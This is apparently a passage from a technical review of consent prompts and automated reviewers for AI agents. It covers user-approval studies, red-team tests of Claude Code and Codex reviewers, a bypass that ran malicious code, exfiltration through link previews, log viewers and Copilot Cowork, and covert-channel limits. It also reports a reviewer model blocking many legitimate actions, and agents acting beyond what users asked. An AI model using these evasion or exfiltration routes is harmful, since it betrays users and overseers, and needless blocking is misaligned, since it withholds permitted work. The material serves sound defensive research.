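### Standing rules that still ask

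The simplest way to reduce the number of prompts is to let users decide in advance. Yan tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action. A second group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. A third group had a model review the actions and refer some of them to the user.

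The standing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but people who used them blocked about 40% of unrequested actions, compared with about 60% for people who approved each action. After adjustment, the gap was 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1).

Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under standing rules, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and only 15 had run automatically. The "never" rules blocked another 31 unrequested actions without asking participants again. Only the "never" rules provided deterministic protection, since an "ask" rule guarantees only that a prompt will appear.

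The agent in Yan's study acted on its own initiative, not because of injections. Some of its actions were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, and a user might reasonably have welcomed them. The reluctance to choose "never" is also understandable, because the user of the invented mailbox could hardly forbid the assistant from sending mail. But a rule that always allowed it would let an attacker use an injection to send anything.

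### Reusing an approval within limits

An "always allow" button usually covers a whole tool, which is much more than most people mean to approve. Someone who clicks it so that an assistant can email a brochure to one customer may have allowed the assistant to email any file to anyone. Wang and colleagues note that such permissions tend only to grow, because few products give users a good way to narrow them.

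*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra et al., 2026) presents ConLeash, a system that limits each approval to a boundary. ConLeash describes an action by where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is, and what the action does, such as reading or deleting. When the assistant tries to send the brochure, the user can approve sending only that file, or any file in the sales folder, to that recipient. Later actions within the boundary run without a prompt. If the assistant then tries to send a file from another folder, ConLeash prompts the user again. The user can also set rules that no later approval can override, such as never sending certain files outside the company.

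On 984 test sequences, mostly generated by a language model, ConLeash made the right decision at 98.2% of the steps. Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions from six software developers, in which the agents made 1,435 tool requests. ConLeash caught 278 of the 291 requests that crossed a boundary. An "always allow" permission for a whole tool never asks again, so it could not catch any. The researchers labelled the crossings using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, so the test measures how well the software follows that definition more than how much harm it prevents.

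In a study of 16 people, participants chose a lasting approval in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary buttons. Lasting approvals presumably carried less risk with ConLeash, because each one covered less. About 42% of the agent's requests then ran without a new prompt, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash.

ConLeash uses ordinary software to compare a request with the approved boundaries, but a language model first has to describe the request in the system's terms. If the model misjudges how sensitive a file is, the software checks a false description. The system also can't express some rules. For example, it couldn't enforce a ban on adding outsiders to calendar events because it had no way to distinguish outside addresses from internal ones.

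### Approving a source instead of each action

PRUDENTIA can reduce the number of prompts by asking the user about the text that led to an action. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the software marks outside text as untrusted and stops the agent from taking important actions on its own after reading it. Suppose an email lists ten tasks that each require an important action. After reading it, the agent could ask for approval ten times, or it could ask the user once to endorse the email as trustworthy and then carry out all ten tasks without another prompt.

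On a standard set of test tasks, FIDES needed up to 1.9 times as many interventions as PRUDENTIA, which builds on it. Kolluri and colleagues counted the interventions on tasks without attacks and assumed that the user would approve every request.

During an attack, one endorsement is riskier than one approval. If the email also contains an injection that the user overlooked, perhaps in text the mail program doesn't display, the endorsement makes the injected instruction trusted too. A user who approved the ten actions separately would at least have had a chance to notice an eleventh that wasn't on the list.

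### Predicting the user's choice

Software can also try to answer consent prompts for the user. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data they would let an assistant share in various situations. They then built a system that predicts a person's choices from their earlier decisions and those of people with similar preferences. Its predictions were right 85.1% of the time. Without any earlier decisions from the person, accuracy was 66.9%, and a history of one to four tasks raised this by about eleven percentage points.

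Errors that release data matter most for security. The system granted 15.2% of the requests that people would have refused. People refused about 31% of the requests in the test data, so the system would wrongly share something in about 47 of every 1,000 requests. The test included only cases where people had answered "always" or "never", and undecided people are presumably harder to predict.

A predicted approval is also a weaker safeguard than it appears, because the user never sees the request. The system bases its prediction on the task, the type of data and the tool requesting it, but not on whether an injected instruction prompted the request. If the user of the invented mailbox normally shares travel dates with a booking tool, the system would probably approve the same transfer even if a stranger's email triggered it.

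Wu and colleagues raised the system's accuracy to 94.4% by having it decide only when it was confident. It then decided only 25.9% of the requests, so the user would still have to answer about three out of every four.

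## How people decide at consent prompts, and automated review as a substitute

A consent prompt protects the user only if the user reads it and refuses when something is wrong. Hossain and colleagues cite studies from long before agents existed, which found that few people read or understood the permission screens they met when installing an app, and that people accepted consent dialogs out of habit when these resembled familiar boilerplate. An agent asks much more often than an app does, and people pay less attention when they have to answer too many prompts, a problem known as approval fatigue. Because of this, Anthropic and OpenAI let a model answer most of the prompts in the user's place.

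### What users do with their prompts

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". These habits are self-reported, and the true level of care is probably lower.

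Practitioners take more care over requests that look risky. About three-quarters said they did so for requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% did so for unexpected requests. This is sensible, but routine-looking requests then get the least scrutiny. In the invented mailbox, an injected message with an ordinary subject line, addressed to a stranger, would look much like the messages the user had approved that morning.

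Usage records show a similar pattern. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent approve 97% of the prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The contrast suggests that they engage more with a plan, which describes a whole piece of work, than with the individual commands that follow, though people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking a design. The 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a user who judged every prompt correctly would also approve 97% of them if that many were harmless.

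Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all the prompts turned off.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. The user's review was a factor in 105. In 80 reports the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. For example, a prompt to run a setup script showed the script's name but not its contents. Faults in the model and in the program around it were more common than either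 of these problems with review, and only 21 reports involved prompt injection. The reports cover only cases that somebody noticed and published, so they can't be used to estimate how often prompts fail.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic ran a controlled test of whether people read permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command could not run, whatever the tester chose.

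Of 1,053 testers shown a dangerous command, only 143 (13.6%) refused it. People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated review, in which a model approves or blocks actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). Its rate did not change with the length of the session.

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but part of it could be because people who clicked quickly were more likely to reach fifty prompts. The study also doesn't show whether attention recovers overnight, which matters for an assistant that asks a few questions every day.

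The main result has other limits. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also sells the automated review that performed better, and its article omits both the list of commands and the number of harmless commands the review would have blocked in the same sessions. But people would have to be more than six times as careful with their own files to match the review, which seems unlikely.

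The test measured how people respond to an obviously dangerous command. An injected action that resembled the user's own task would be harder for people to spot, and possibly for the model too.

### What a person adds to automated review

One compromise is to keep both human approval and automated review, and let either one stop a command. Anthropic reports that the review blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people refused six that the review had allowed.

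| | Review blocked | Review allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Automated review alone missed 116 commands (11.0%). Adding a human check would have reduced that to 110 (10.4%). To catch those six commands, the user would have to go back to answering every prompt, which is the burden that automated review is meant to remove.

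The testers also did worse on the commands that the automated review missed, apparently because some commands were hard for both. They refused six of those 116 commands, but would have refused about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to the review's.

The protection from automated review depends heavily on what the software does with a flagged command. If it asked the user instead of blocking the command, and users answered as the testers did, they would approve 800 of the 937 flagged commands, and the share stopped would drop from 89% to 13%. The real result should be better, because users would presumably pay more attention to a prompt with a warning than to an ordinary one. But most of the protection in Anthropic's figures comes from users being unable to approve a blocked command out of habit.

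Claude Code usually returns a blocked action to the agent, which looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, it goes back to asking the user. This is the same kind of prompt that most testers approved, although the sudden return of prompts would at least be a sign of trouble.

### Asking less often

In Yan's August 2026 study, people with standing rules saw fewer prompts than people who had to approve each action, but they also blocked fewer unrequested actions. This suggests that fatigue is not the only reason people decide badly at consent prompts.

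People with standing rules approved 66.8% of the prompts they saw for unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% for people who saw a prompt for every action. The gap appeared for all seven unrequested actions. For reading the user's private messages, the rates were 73.9% and 35.3%. Yan's data don't show why. The two groups of prompts are not fully comparable, because participants who had chosen "never" for a category did not see its prompts. People may also have relaxed once they had written rules, treating any request that reached them as already checked.

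Participants sometimes approved actions they had said an assistant should never take when asked before the task. In 56 cases, participants were later shown a prompt for such an action, and they approved it in 24. Participants in all groups reported a similarly high sense of control.

In the group with automated review, the model let eight of the 18 actions run and sent ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. Those seven could therefore run only if a person approved them, which happened 46.1% of the time. Blocking all ten would have stopped all seven, but also three actions that the task required.

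People in the study, which included no injections, spent only about two minutes on their decisions, too little to cause much fatigue. This suggests that people approve things for other reasons, such as a general willingness to let a helpful assistant carry on.

### How automated review works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers. One scans web pages, files and other tool results before the agent reads them. If the text looks like an injection, the scanner adds a warning, but the agent still receives the text. The other layer reviews what the agent tries to do:

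1. Ordinary software allows actions that only read data, and edits to files inside the project folder.
2. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier. In the original version this was the model Claude Sonnet 4.6.
3. The classifier gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

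The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool requests, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. This keeps an injected email away from the classifier and stops a hijacked agent from arguing that an action is safe. However, the classifier also lacks facts that appear only in tool results, such as who owns the file the agent is trying to delete.

On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick answer alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the reasoning step reduced this to 0.4%. But the reasoning step also raised the share of 1,000 artificial exfiltration attempts that got past the classifier from 1.8% to 5.7%. The full system missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far without any attacker, and with so few cases the true rate is very uncertain.

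In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise overwriting the project's history. Anthropic has since made data exfiltration a category that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks for it. This still depends on a model classifying the action correctly, so it is a weaker barrier than having no network connection.

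In OpenAI's version, Auto-review, Codex works freely inside a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews only its requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so users were interrupted three times instead of 720.

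Automated review depends on where the sandbox boundary lies. OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review* warns that the review covers only requests to cross that boundary. If Codex deletes the wrong file inside the sandbox, Auto-review never receives a request.

### Tests against injections

Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review in April 2026 with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the reviewing model. It refused 99.3% of artificial injection cases in which the agent tried to run an attacker's code, expose secrets or upload data. The rate was 90.2% when the cases also included destructive deletions and data tampering, although the researchers thought many of the extra misses were not serious. Human and automated attacks carried out for OpenAI also found ways to mislead the system into approving commands. OpenAI was working on fixes but doesn't expect this type of system ever to give deterministic guarantees.

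Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test both products as they stood on 17 July 2026 (Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5). The company tried each of 72 injection scenarios ten times, for 720 attempts per model. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Product and model | Without review | With automated review |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
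| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Review contributed little to the zero, because the three Claude models had already resisted nearly every attack before any review. An average of 0.09% would be about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The Codex figures are more informative about review itself. There, review reduced the number of successful attacks from 137 to 42, a large improvement, but more than one in twenty attempts still succeeded. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published these results.

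Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models it tested. Ten tries at one scenario are also not independent tests. If each of the 72 scenarios counts as one test, zero successes would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

Anthropic also gave Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, two weeks to look for weaknesses. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, and the miss rate fell to 7%. The miss rate also fell on attacks Anthropic had never seen, so the classifier had not just learned the examples. Anthropic's article, published in August, doesn't name the model that ran the classifier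 in this test.

Apollo designed the attacks to find failures, and the 7% applies only once an agent has already proposed the harmful action, so it is not the failure rate a user would see in ordinary work. It is still useful for estimating the risk from a determined attacker. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of ten different harmful requests would get past the classifier would be about 52%.

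In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that automated review is better than asking people to approve actions all day. But he pointed out that it missed 11% of dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results.

Less than three weeks later, Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reported that Johann Rehberger had got malicious code to run while Opus 5 worked under automated review. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, gives Rehberger's results, which total ten successes in fifteen runs across three set-ups. Rehberger describes these as small samples, not a general success rate.

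The setup assumed that the agent and its reviewer could recognise what a command would do before it ran, and that assumption failed. In a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program afterwards and tried to stop it, but the review blocked the attempt. Willison later added a reader's correction that the model had never followed an attacker's instruction, so this was not a prompt injection in the usual sense. The zero from Trajectory Labs is therefore still valid for what it measured, even though the malicious program ran on the computer. Rehberger and Willison recommend isolating unattended agents, restricting their network access and keeping passwords and keys out of their reach.

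### Newer models and unstated limits

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, published in November. They used Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 as the agent and Sonnet 5 as the reviewer, Codex with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and the open-source agent Qwen Code with Qwen 3.7 Max in both roles. The 128 main tasks contained no attacks, but the requests left some limits unstated. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files without saying that colleagues' files must stay.

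The reviewers approved most of the actions that went beyond the intended limits. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24, Codex's 78 of 84, and Qwen Code's 28 of 35. These rates are much higher than the 11% in Anthropic's study, but the tasks were different. For 132 of the 143 actions, the rule the action broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. A careful person in the reviewer's place could not have known the rule either, but might have asked.

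A stronger reviewing model did not solve this. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more with larger models from the same companies. Claude Opus 5.5 missed only one of 24, but this was because it refused to answer at the reasoning step, which Claude Code treats as a block. In another set of tasks, it also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions, compared with 23 for the usual reviewer.

Stating the limits helped much more. When Yang and colleagues added one sentence of rules to each request and resubmitted the same actions, the miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The reviewers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules in view, they proposed no actions outside the limits in 384 runs. However, the rules came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were more complete and correct than a busy user's would be.

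Some mistakes remained even with clear rules. Codex's reviewer rates how well the user has authorised an action and how much damage it could do. In one run it approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. A fixed rule against unauthorised actions would have stopped all of them.

Yang and colleagues also gave each agent 244 tasks containing prompt injections from a public benchmark. No agent sent its reviewer an action outside the task's limits, so these runs measured only how often the reviewers blocked legitimate work. The attacks didn't adapt to the defence, so we still don't know how well these newer reviewers withstand a skilled attacker.

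The same difficulty would arise in the invented mailbox if the user asked the assistant to "reply to anyone who needs an answer". It's unclear whether that includes strangers, or whether a reply may include a contract. If the user added that the assistant may write only to existing contacts and may not attach files, the reviewer would probably do much better. But enforcing rules that precise doesn't require a model, because the mail program can check the contact list and refuse attachments itself.

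### Reviewing effects instead of words

Some dangers don't appear in the request. The same cleanup command may delete temporary files when run in one folder and source code when run in another, depending on a file that the command executes. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that first runs each command in a container, an isolated environment with no network connection. Caper records which files changed and which connections the command attempted, and a reviewing model reads a summary. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

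On 682 programming tasks, 275 of which contained injected instructions, harm occurred in 6.7% with Caper, 14.8% with Claude Code's automated review and 19.7% with no approval step. In a second set, where the harm was hidden in a tool the user had asked the agent to run, the rates were 7.8%, 62.7% and 71.6% respectively. Both tests used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewing model, so they evaluate the design of Anthropic's review system but not the models Anthropic supplies with it.

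Seeing the effects also reduced false alarms. In the second set, the same reviewing model blocked 61.8% of harmless tasks when it had only the session's text, and 1.0% when it had Caper's summary. But the benchmarks didn't include attackers who adapted to Caper, and a program could behave well in the trial run and badly later. Software also can't try out sending an email and then take it back, though a request to send one contains the recipient and the attachments.

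### Which decisions to leave to people

Anthropic made automated review the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 extended the default to every plan. In late October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. Anthropic's published tests cover only Claude Code, and a reviewer that judges shell commands well may be worse at judging whether a salary letter should go to an accountant.

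The case for replacing manual approval with automated review rests on how people behave. Anthropic concedes that automated review is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For someone who approves nearly everything, or has turned the prompts off, automated review is a clear improvement. Data from real sessions provide weaker support for the change. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

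Using the same automated reviewer for everyone also carries a risk. If an attacker sends one message to 10,000 mailboxes and people review the actions themselves, a few suspicious people will probably refuse the action and report it. A request that misleads the reviewing model may get through for most of the 10,000, without anyone seeing a prompt. The model's answers vary somewhat, though far less than people's habits do. In Yang and colleagues' repeated tests, Claude Code's reviewer missed 10, 13 and 16 of the same 24 actions.

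Automated review is therefore a good replacement for the hundreds of prompts that people barely read, but a poor one for a fixed rule. In the invented mailbox, the mail program could block all 200 confidential messages from being sent outside the company, and automated review could handle calendar entries and replies to colleagues. The user would then see a prompt only when the assistant tried to send a file to a new address, perhaps once or twice a week. People might well read prompts that rare, but none of these studies tested them.

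## Exfiltration routes that no rule anticipated

Asking the user to approve mail to new addresses does not stop data from leaving by another route. Blocking rules have the same weakness, because each one covers only a route that somebody has already thought of. New routes keep appearing because a route often depends on two programs, one in which the agent writes the data and another that later displays or processes it. Ten connected programs make 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more. Each program may work as intended, so testing them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

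### Safe in one window, unsafe in another

Many people talk to their agents through messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram. When a message contains a link, these apps can request the page from its server to show a preview of its title and a small picture. A link can therefore send data as soon as the agent's message arrives, even if the user never clicks it. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that OpenClaw, a popular agent, was vulnerable to this under its default Telegram settings. OpenClaw has a setting that turns the previews off. PromptArmor would also like messaging companies to let developers turn them off for individual chats.

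Another route was the log viewer on OpenAI's site, where companies that build on OpenAI's models can read past conversations. The viewer displayed the images in the model's answers. Suppose a bank's assistant blocks an answer that contains a suspicious image and flags it for review. When a developer opens the log to investigate, the developer's browser requests the image, and that request can leak the customer's data.

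The bank could have removed images from answers, shown plain text only or set a strict content security policy, but these measures protect only the bank's own window. Flagging the answer made the leak more likely, because it led somebody to open the log. According to PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs*, the company reported the flaw on 17 November 2025, and the contractor that sorts such reports for OpenAI closed it as "Not applicable". OpenAI reopened the report on 22 January 2026, after PromptArmor had published it, and indicated that a fix was under way.

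### Copilot Cowork and messages to oneself

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is supposed to ask before it sends an email or posts in Teams, but it didn't ask when the only recipient was its own user, and the user had no setting to change this. These messages could still leak data, because Outlook and Teams loaded images from outside servers when the user opened them, which sent those servers any data in the images' addresses.

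An image address is too short to hold many documents, but it can hold links to them. Cowork can obtain download links that anyone who has them can use without signing in. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* shows that an attacker who received these links could download the complete files.

In the demonstration, the injection was in a skill, a file of reusable instructions that the user had uploaded. The user then asked for a recap of the week's work. Cowork completed the theft in all five trials and never asked for approval. Its record of the task listed the Teams message but did not show its contents. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, searched more thoroughly and leaked more documents than the model Cowork selected automatically. Users can also schedule the recap to run by itself every week, and the theft would then repeat with nobody watching.

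Willison added the case to his log on 26 May 2026. PromptArmor treats it as a risk in the product's design, not a bug, and mentions no fix. It advises administrators to limit what users can open and to block downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites. Blocking downloads also prevents people from opening the files in Word or Excel, so they can view them only in a browser.

A rule against loading any image whose URL was written by a model would have stopped the theft, but only if Outlook and Teams had applied it too. The developer of the hypothetical mail assistant could enforce such a rule in the summary window, but not in Telegram or another company's log viewer.

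### How much a covert channel can carry

An agent's choices can leak private information even if every display and connection that could carry private text is blocked. A covert channel sends information through behavior that the rules permit and an outsider can observe. In Microsoft's example, an outsider who sees whether the agent uses a tool learns the answer to one yes-or-no question, which is one bit of information. A filter that searches for private text would not detect this.

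The amount that can leak this way is limited by the number of steps the agent takes, *k*, and the number of permitted behaviors that an outsider can tell apart at each step, *N*, counting "do nothing" as one of them.

1. One step has *N* possible outcomes. Two steps have *N* × *N*, and *k* steps have at most *N*ᵏ.
2. The outsider sees one of these sequences, so the sequences can distinguish at most *N*ᵏ different secrets.
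3. Picking out one of *M* possibilities takes log₂(*M*) bits. The leak is therefore at most log₂(*N*ᵏ), which equals *k* × log₂(*N*).

Microsoft's example has *N* = 2 and *k* = 1, which gives one bit. In a larger case, an agent may open only addresses that are already public, and an attacker's website has 1,024 of them. The attacker sees which address the agent opens on each visit. Each visit can therefore reveal up to log₂(1,024) = 10 bits, and five visits can reveal up to 50. The table shows how many visits it would take to leak different secrets.

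| Secret | Size in bits | Visits needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| A yes-or-no fact | 1 | 1 |
| A six-digit code | about 20 | 2 |
| A random 128-bit access key | 128 | 13 |
| A 10,000-word document, tightly compressed | about 60,000 | about 6,000 |

The last row assumes about 60,000 characters, compressed to one bit each. Without compression, at eight bits per character, the document would need about 48,000 visits. The public-address rule therefore protects long documents from this channel very well but does little to protect short codes. Leaking a short code can also expose much more data, since a login code may give access to the whole mailbox, just as a short link gave access to whole files in the Cowork case.

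The formula gives a ceiling, and a real leak would usually be smaller because the model makes mistakes and some requests never arrive. But defenders can easily underestimate *N*. If the outsider can also see when the agent acts, distinguishable delays multiply the number of behaviors. The bits also add up across steps, so ten sessions of five visits could reveal 500 bits.

### Lowering the ceiling

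Reducing the number of visits helps much more than reducing the number of choices. Halving *N* from 1,024 to 512 reduces the leak by one bit per visit, or five bits over five visits, while cutting the visits from five to two reduces it by 30 bits. A hard cap on web requests is therefore a strong control for an agent that needs few of them. An assistant that only summarises unread mail needs none, so *k* can be set to zero, which closes this channel.

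Embrace The Red suggests that the software could either keep a copy of each page for a few minutes, so that a repeated request never reaches the website, or forbid the agent to open the same address twice in a session. Both measures stop an attacker from reusing a small set of addresses. If the attacker can observe only 36 addresses, a ban on repeats limits the total leak to about 140 bits, however long the session lasts.

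With 1,024 addresses and five visits, the ban on repeat visits barely lowers the ceiling, which stays just under 50 bits, because an attacker with so many addresses has little need to repeat any. The ceiling drops to about 43 bits if the requests also arrive in an unreliable order, since the attacker then learns which five addresses the agent opened but not the sequence. Serving every page from a stored copy, as OpenAI does in Lockdown Mode, works better, because *N* is then 1 and the channel carries zero bits.

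### Checking content, destination or provenance

Software that inspects outgoing data can check what the data is, where it is going, or where it came from. Two studies from 2026 tested the first two kinds of check.

Lan and colleagues gave a small open model, qwen2.5:7b, a secret and asked it to summarise a web page that contained an injection. Without any defence, the secret leaked in all 30 runs. They repeated the attack 30 times with each defence. A warning in the developer's instructions reduced the leak rate to 66.7%, and tags around the outside text made no difference. With an allow-list of domains, the agent still tried to send the secret in every run, but the software blocked every attempt.

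Two content filters also ended with no leaks, but those results are harder to interpret. The agent tried to send data in only 23.3% of the runs with a filter for suspicious keywords, and in none of the runs with a filter for random-looking strings. The second filter had nothing to block, so its result is weak evidence of how well it works. Both filters also examine one request at a time. In Lan and colleagues' main experiment, splitting the secret across four requests reduced the share of runs in which the first request contained recognisable sensitive data from 96.7% to 26.3%. Splitting also made the attacks fail more often.

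Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested content checks more severely. Their agent held a secret that it was allowed to send to only one trusted server. They ran each attack on a harmless page and on a page with an injection, and counted it as a success only if the agent leaked the secret on the injected page but not on the harmless one. Their simplest guard searched outgoing data for the exact secret, which stopped plain copies, but the model could still send the secret in an altered form. They then improved the guard to undo the alterations they expected, and tested it on others that they had held back.

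The table gives the share of attempts that leaked. The first three rows used GPT-4o, the fourth used qwen2.5:7b and the last two used a small Llama model, so the rows show the effect of each defence, not which model was safer.

| Check | Study | Without the check | With it |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Content: exact match | Rahman and Kim | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| Content: improved guard, expected alterations | Rahman and Kim | 56.7% | 0% |
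| Content: improved guard, other alterations | Rahman and Kim | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Destination: allow-list | Lan and colleagues | 100% | 0% |
| Destination: allow-list | Rahman and Kim | 21.2% | 0% |
| Isolation: separate planner and reader | Rahman and Kim | 21.2% | 0% |

The improved guard gave no protection against three alterations it had not been written for. One got through every time, and the model never leaked the secret with the other two, so the guard had nothing to block. Telling the model what to protect was similarly unreliable. A policy against revealing the secret "in any form" reduced the leak rate from 31.9% to 0%, but the rate was 48.8% when Rahman and Kim removed those words and listed only particular behaviors.

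Allow-lists don't depend on recognising the secret, so altering it or splitting it up makes no difference. They were bound to show zero leaks in both studies, because both sent the data to a server that was not on the list. The many leaks through Microsoft, Google and Anthropic domains used servers that were on an allow-list.

The last row of the table describes an agent split into two parts. One part plans the agent's actions without seeing the page, and the other reads the page but has no access to the secret. The split agent still summarized nine of ten harmless pages correctly. Rahman and Kim acknowledge that this test was easy because the plan never depended on the page's content.

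Both studies recommend a provenance check, but neither tested one. In the mailbox, such a check would identify a sentence as coming from a salary letter even if the model had rephrased it too thoroughly for any filter to recognise. To do this, the software has to track the data while the agent works.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control, which dates from the 1970s, labels data and carries those labels along as software copies and combines the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in a Microsoft research system called FIDES.

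FIDES gives every piece of data two labels, which are separate from the sensitivity labels on files. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and combined data is untrusted if any part of it is. The reader label lists the people who may see the data, and combined data may go only to people on every part's list. Nobody can say exactly which parts of the input shaped a model's answer, so FIDES gives the answer the combined labels of everything the model had read.

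In the invented mailbox, the labels could look like this:

| Data | Integrity | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The stranger's email | Untrusted | User, stranger |
| A salary letter from the personnel manager | Trusted | User, personnel manager |
| Anything the model writes after reading all three | Untrusted | User |

Before each tool call, ordinary software can apply two rules. The integrity rule allows a consequential action, such as sending mail, only if the request for it is trusted. The reader rule allows data to go only to people on the data's reader list. If the stranger's injection makes the assistant try to mail the salary to the stranger, the software blocks the action because it breaks both rules, whatever justification the model generates.

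Unfortunately, the same rules also stop harmless work. Once the assistant has read the stranger's email, everything it writes is untrusted, so it can no longer send the summary that the user asked for. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. Suppose the user says "summarise my unread mail and send the summary to my manager":

1. The planning model requests the unread mail. The software stores the messages and gives the model only a name for them, such as "mail 1".
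2. The planning model asks for a summary of "mail 1". A separate model with no tools reads the messages and writes it, and the software stores the result as "summary 1".
3. The planning model asks to send "summary 1" to the manager. The software checks the rules, inserts the text and sends it.

The user asked for the message to be sent and chose the recipient, so the action passes the integrity rule even though the message text is untrusted. It would still fail the reader rule, because a summary of many people's mail may have no permitted reader except the user. A developer can make an exception when the request is trusted, on the assumption that the user meant to share the summary.

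The stranger can still mislead the model that writes the summary. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the summary empty. The manager would then receive a useless message, but no data would reach the stranger.

Some tasks require the planning model to learn something from the mail, for example whether anyone has asked for a meeting. FIDES can force the separate model to answer only yes or no. The answer may be false, but an attacker who controls it has only one bit of influence over the plan. This limit comes from the formula for covert channels, which applies to what an attacker sends in as well as to what leaks out. With a choice of three tasks, the limit would be log₂(3), about 1.6 bits.

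### What FIDES stopped and what it cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 injected tasks in four simulated settings. With GPT-4o as the model, an ordinary agent carried out 152 injections. Hiding untrusted text reduced this to 21. Some injections still succeeded because the planning model could choose to open the hidden text. With the rules switched on, the agent carried out no injections.

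The rules also reduced the ordinary agent's count of successful attacks to zero, so they provide the security, and hiding text mainly recovers some of the lost usefulness. The zero also depends on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still recorded three successes against FIDES. Costa and colleagues inspected such cases and excluded any in which the software had blocked the action, the rules had permitted it, or the injection had changed only the wording of a text. But changing the wording would be a success for an attacker who wanted to falsify a summary.

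The next table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

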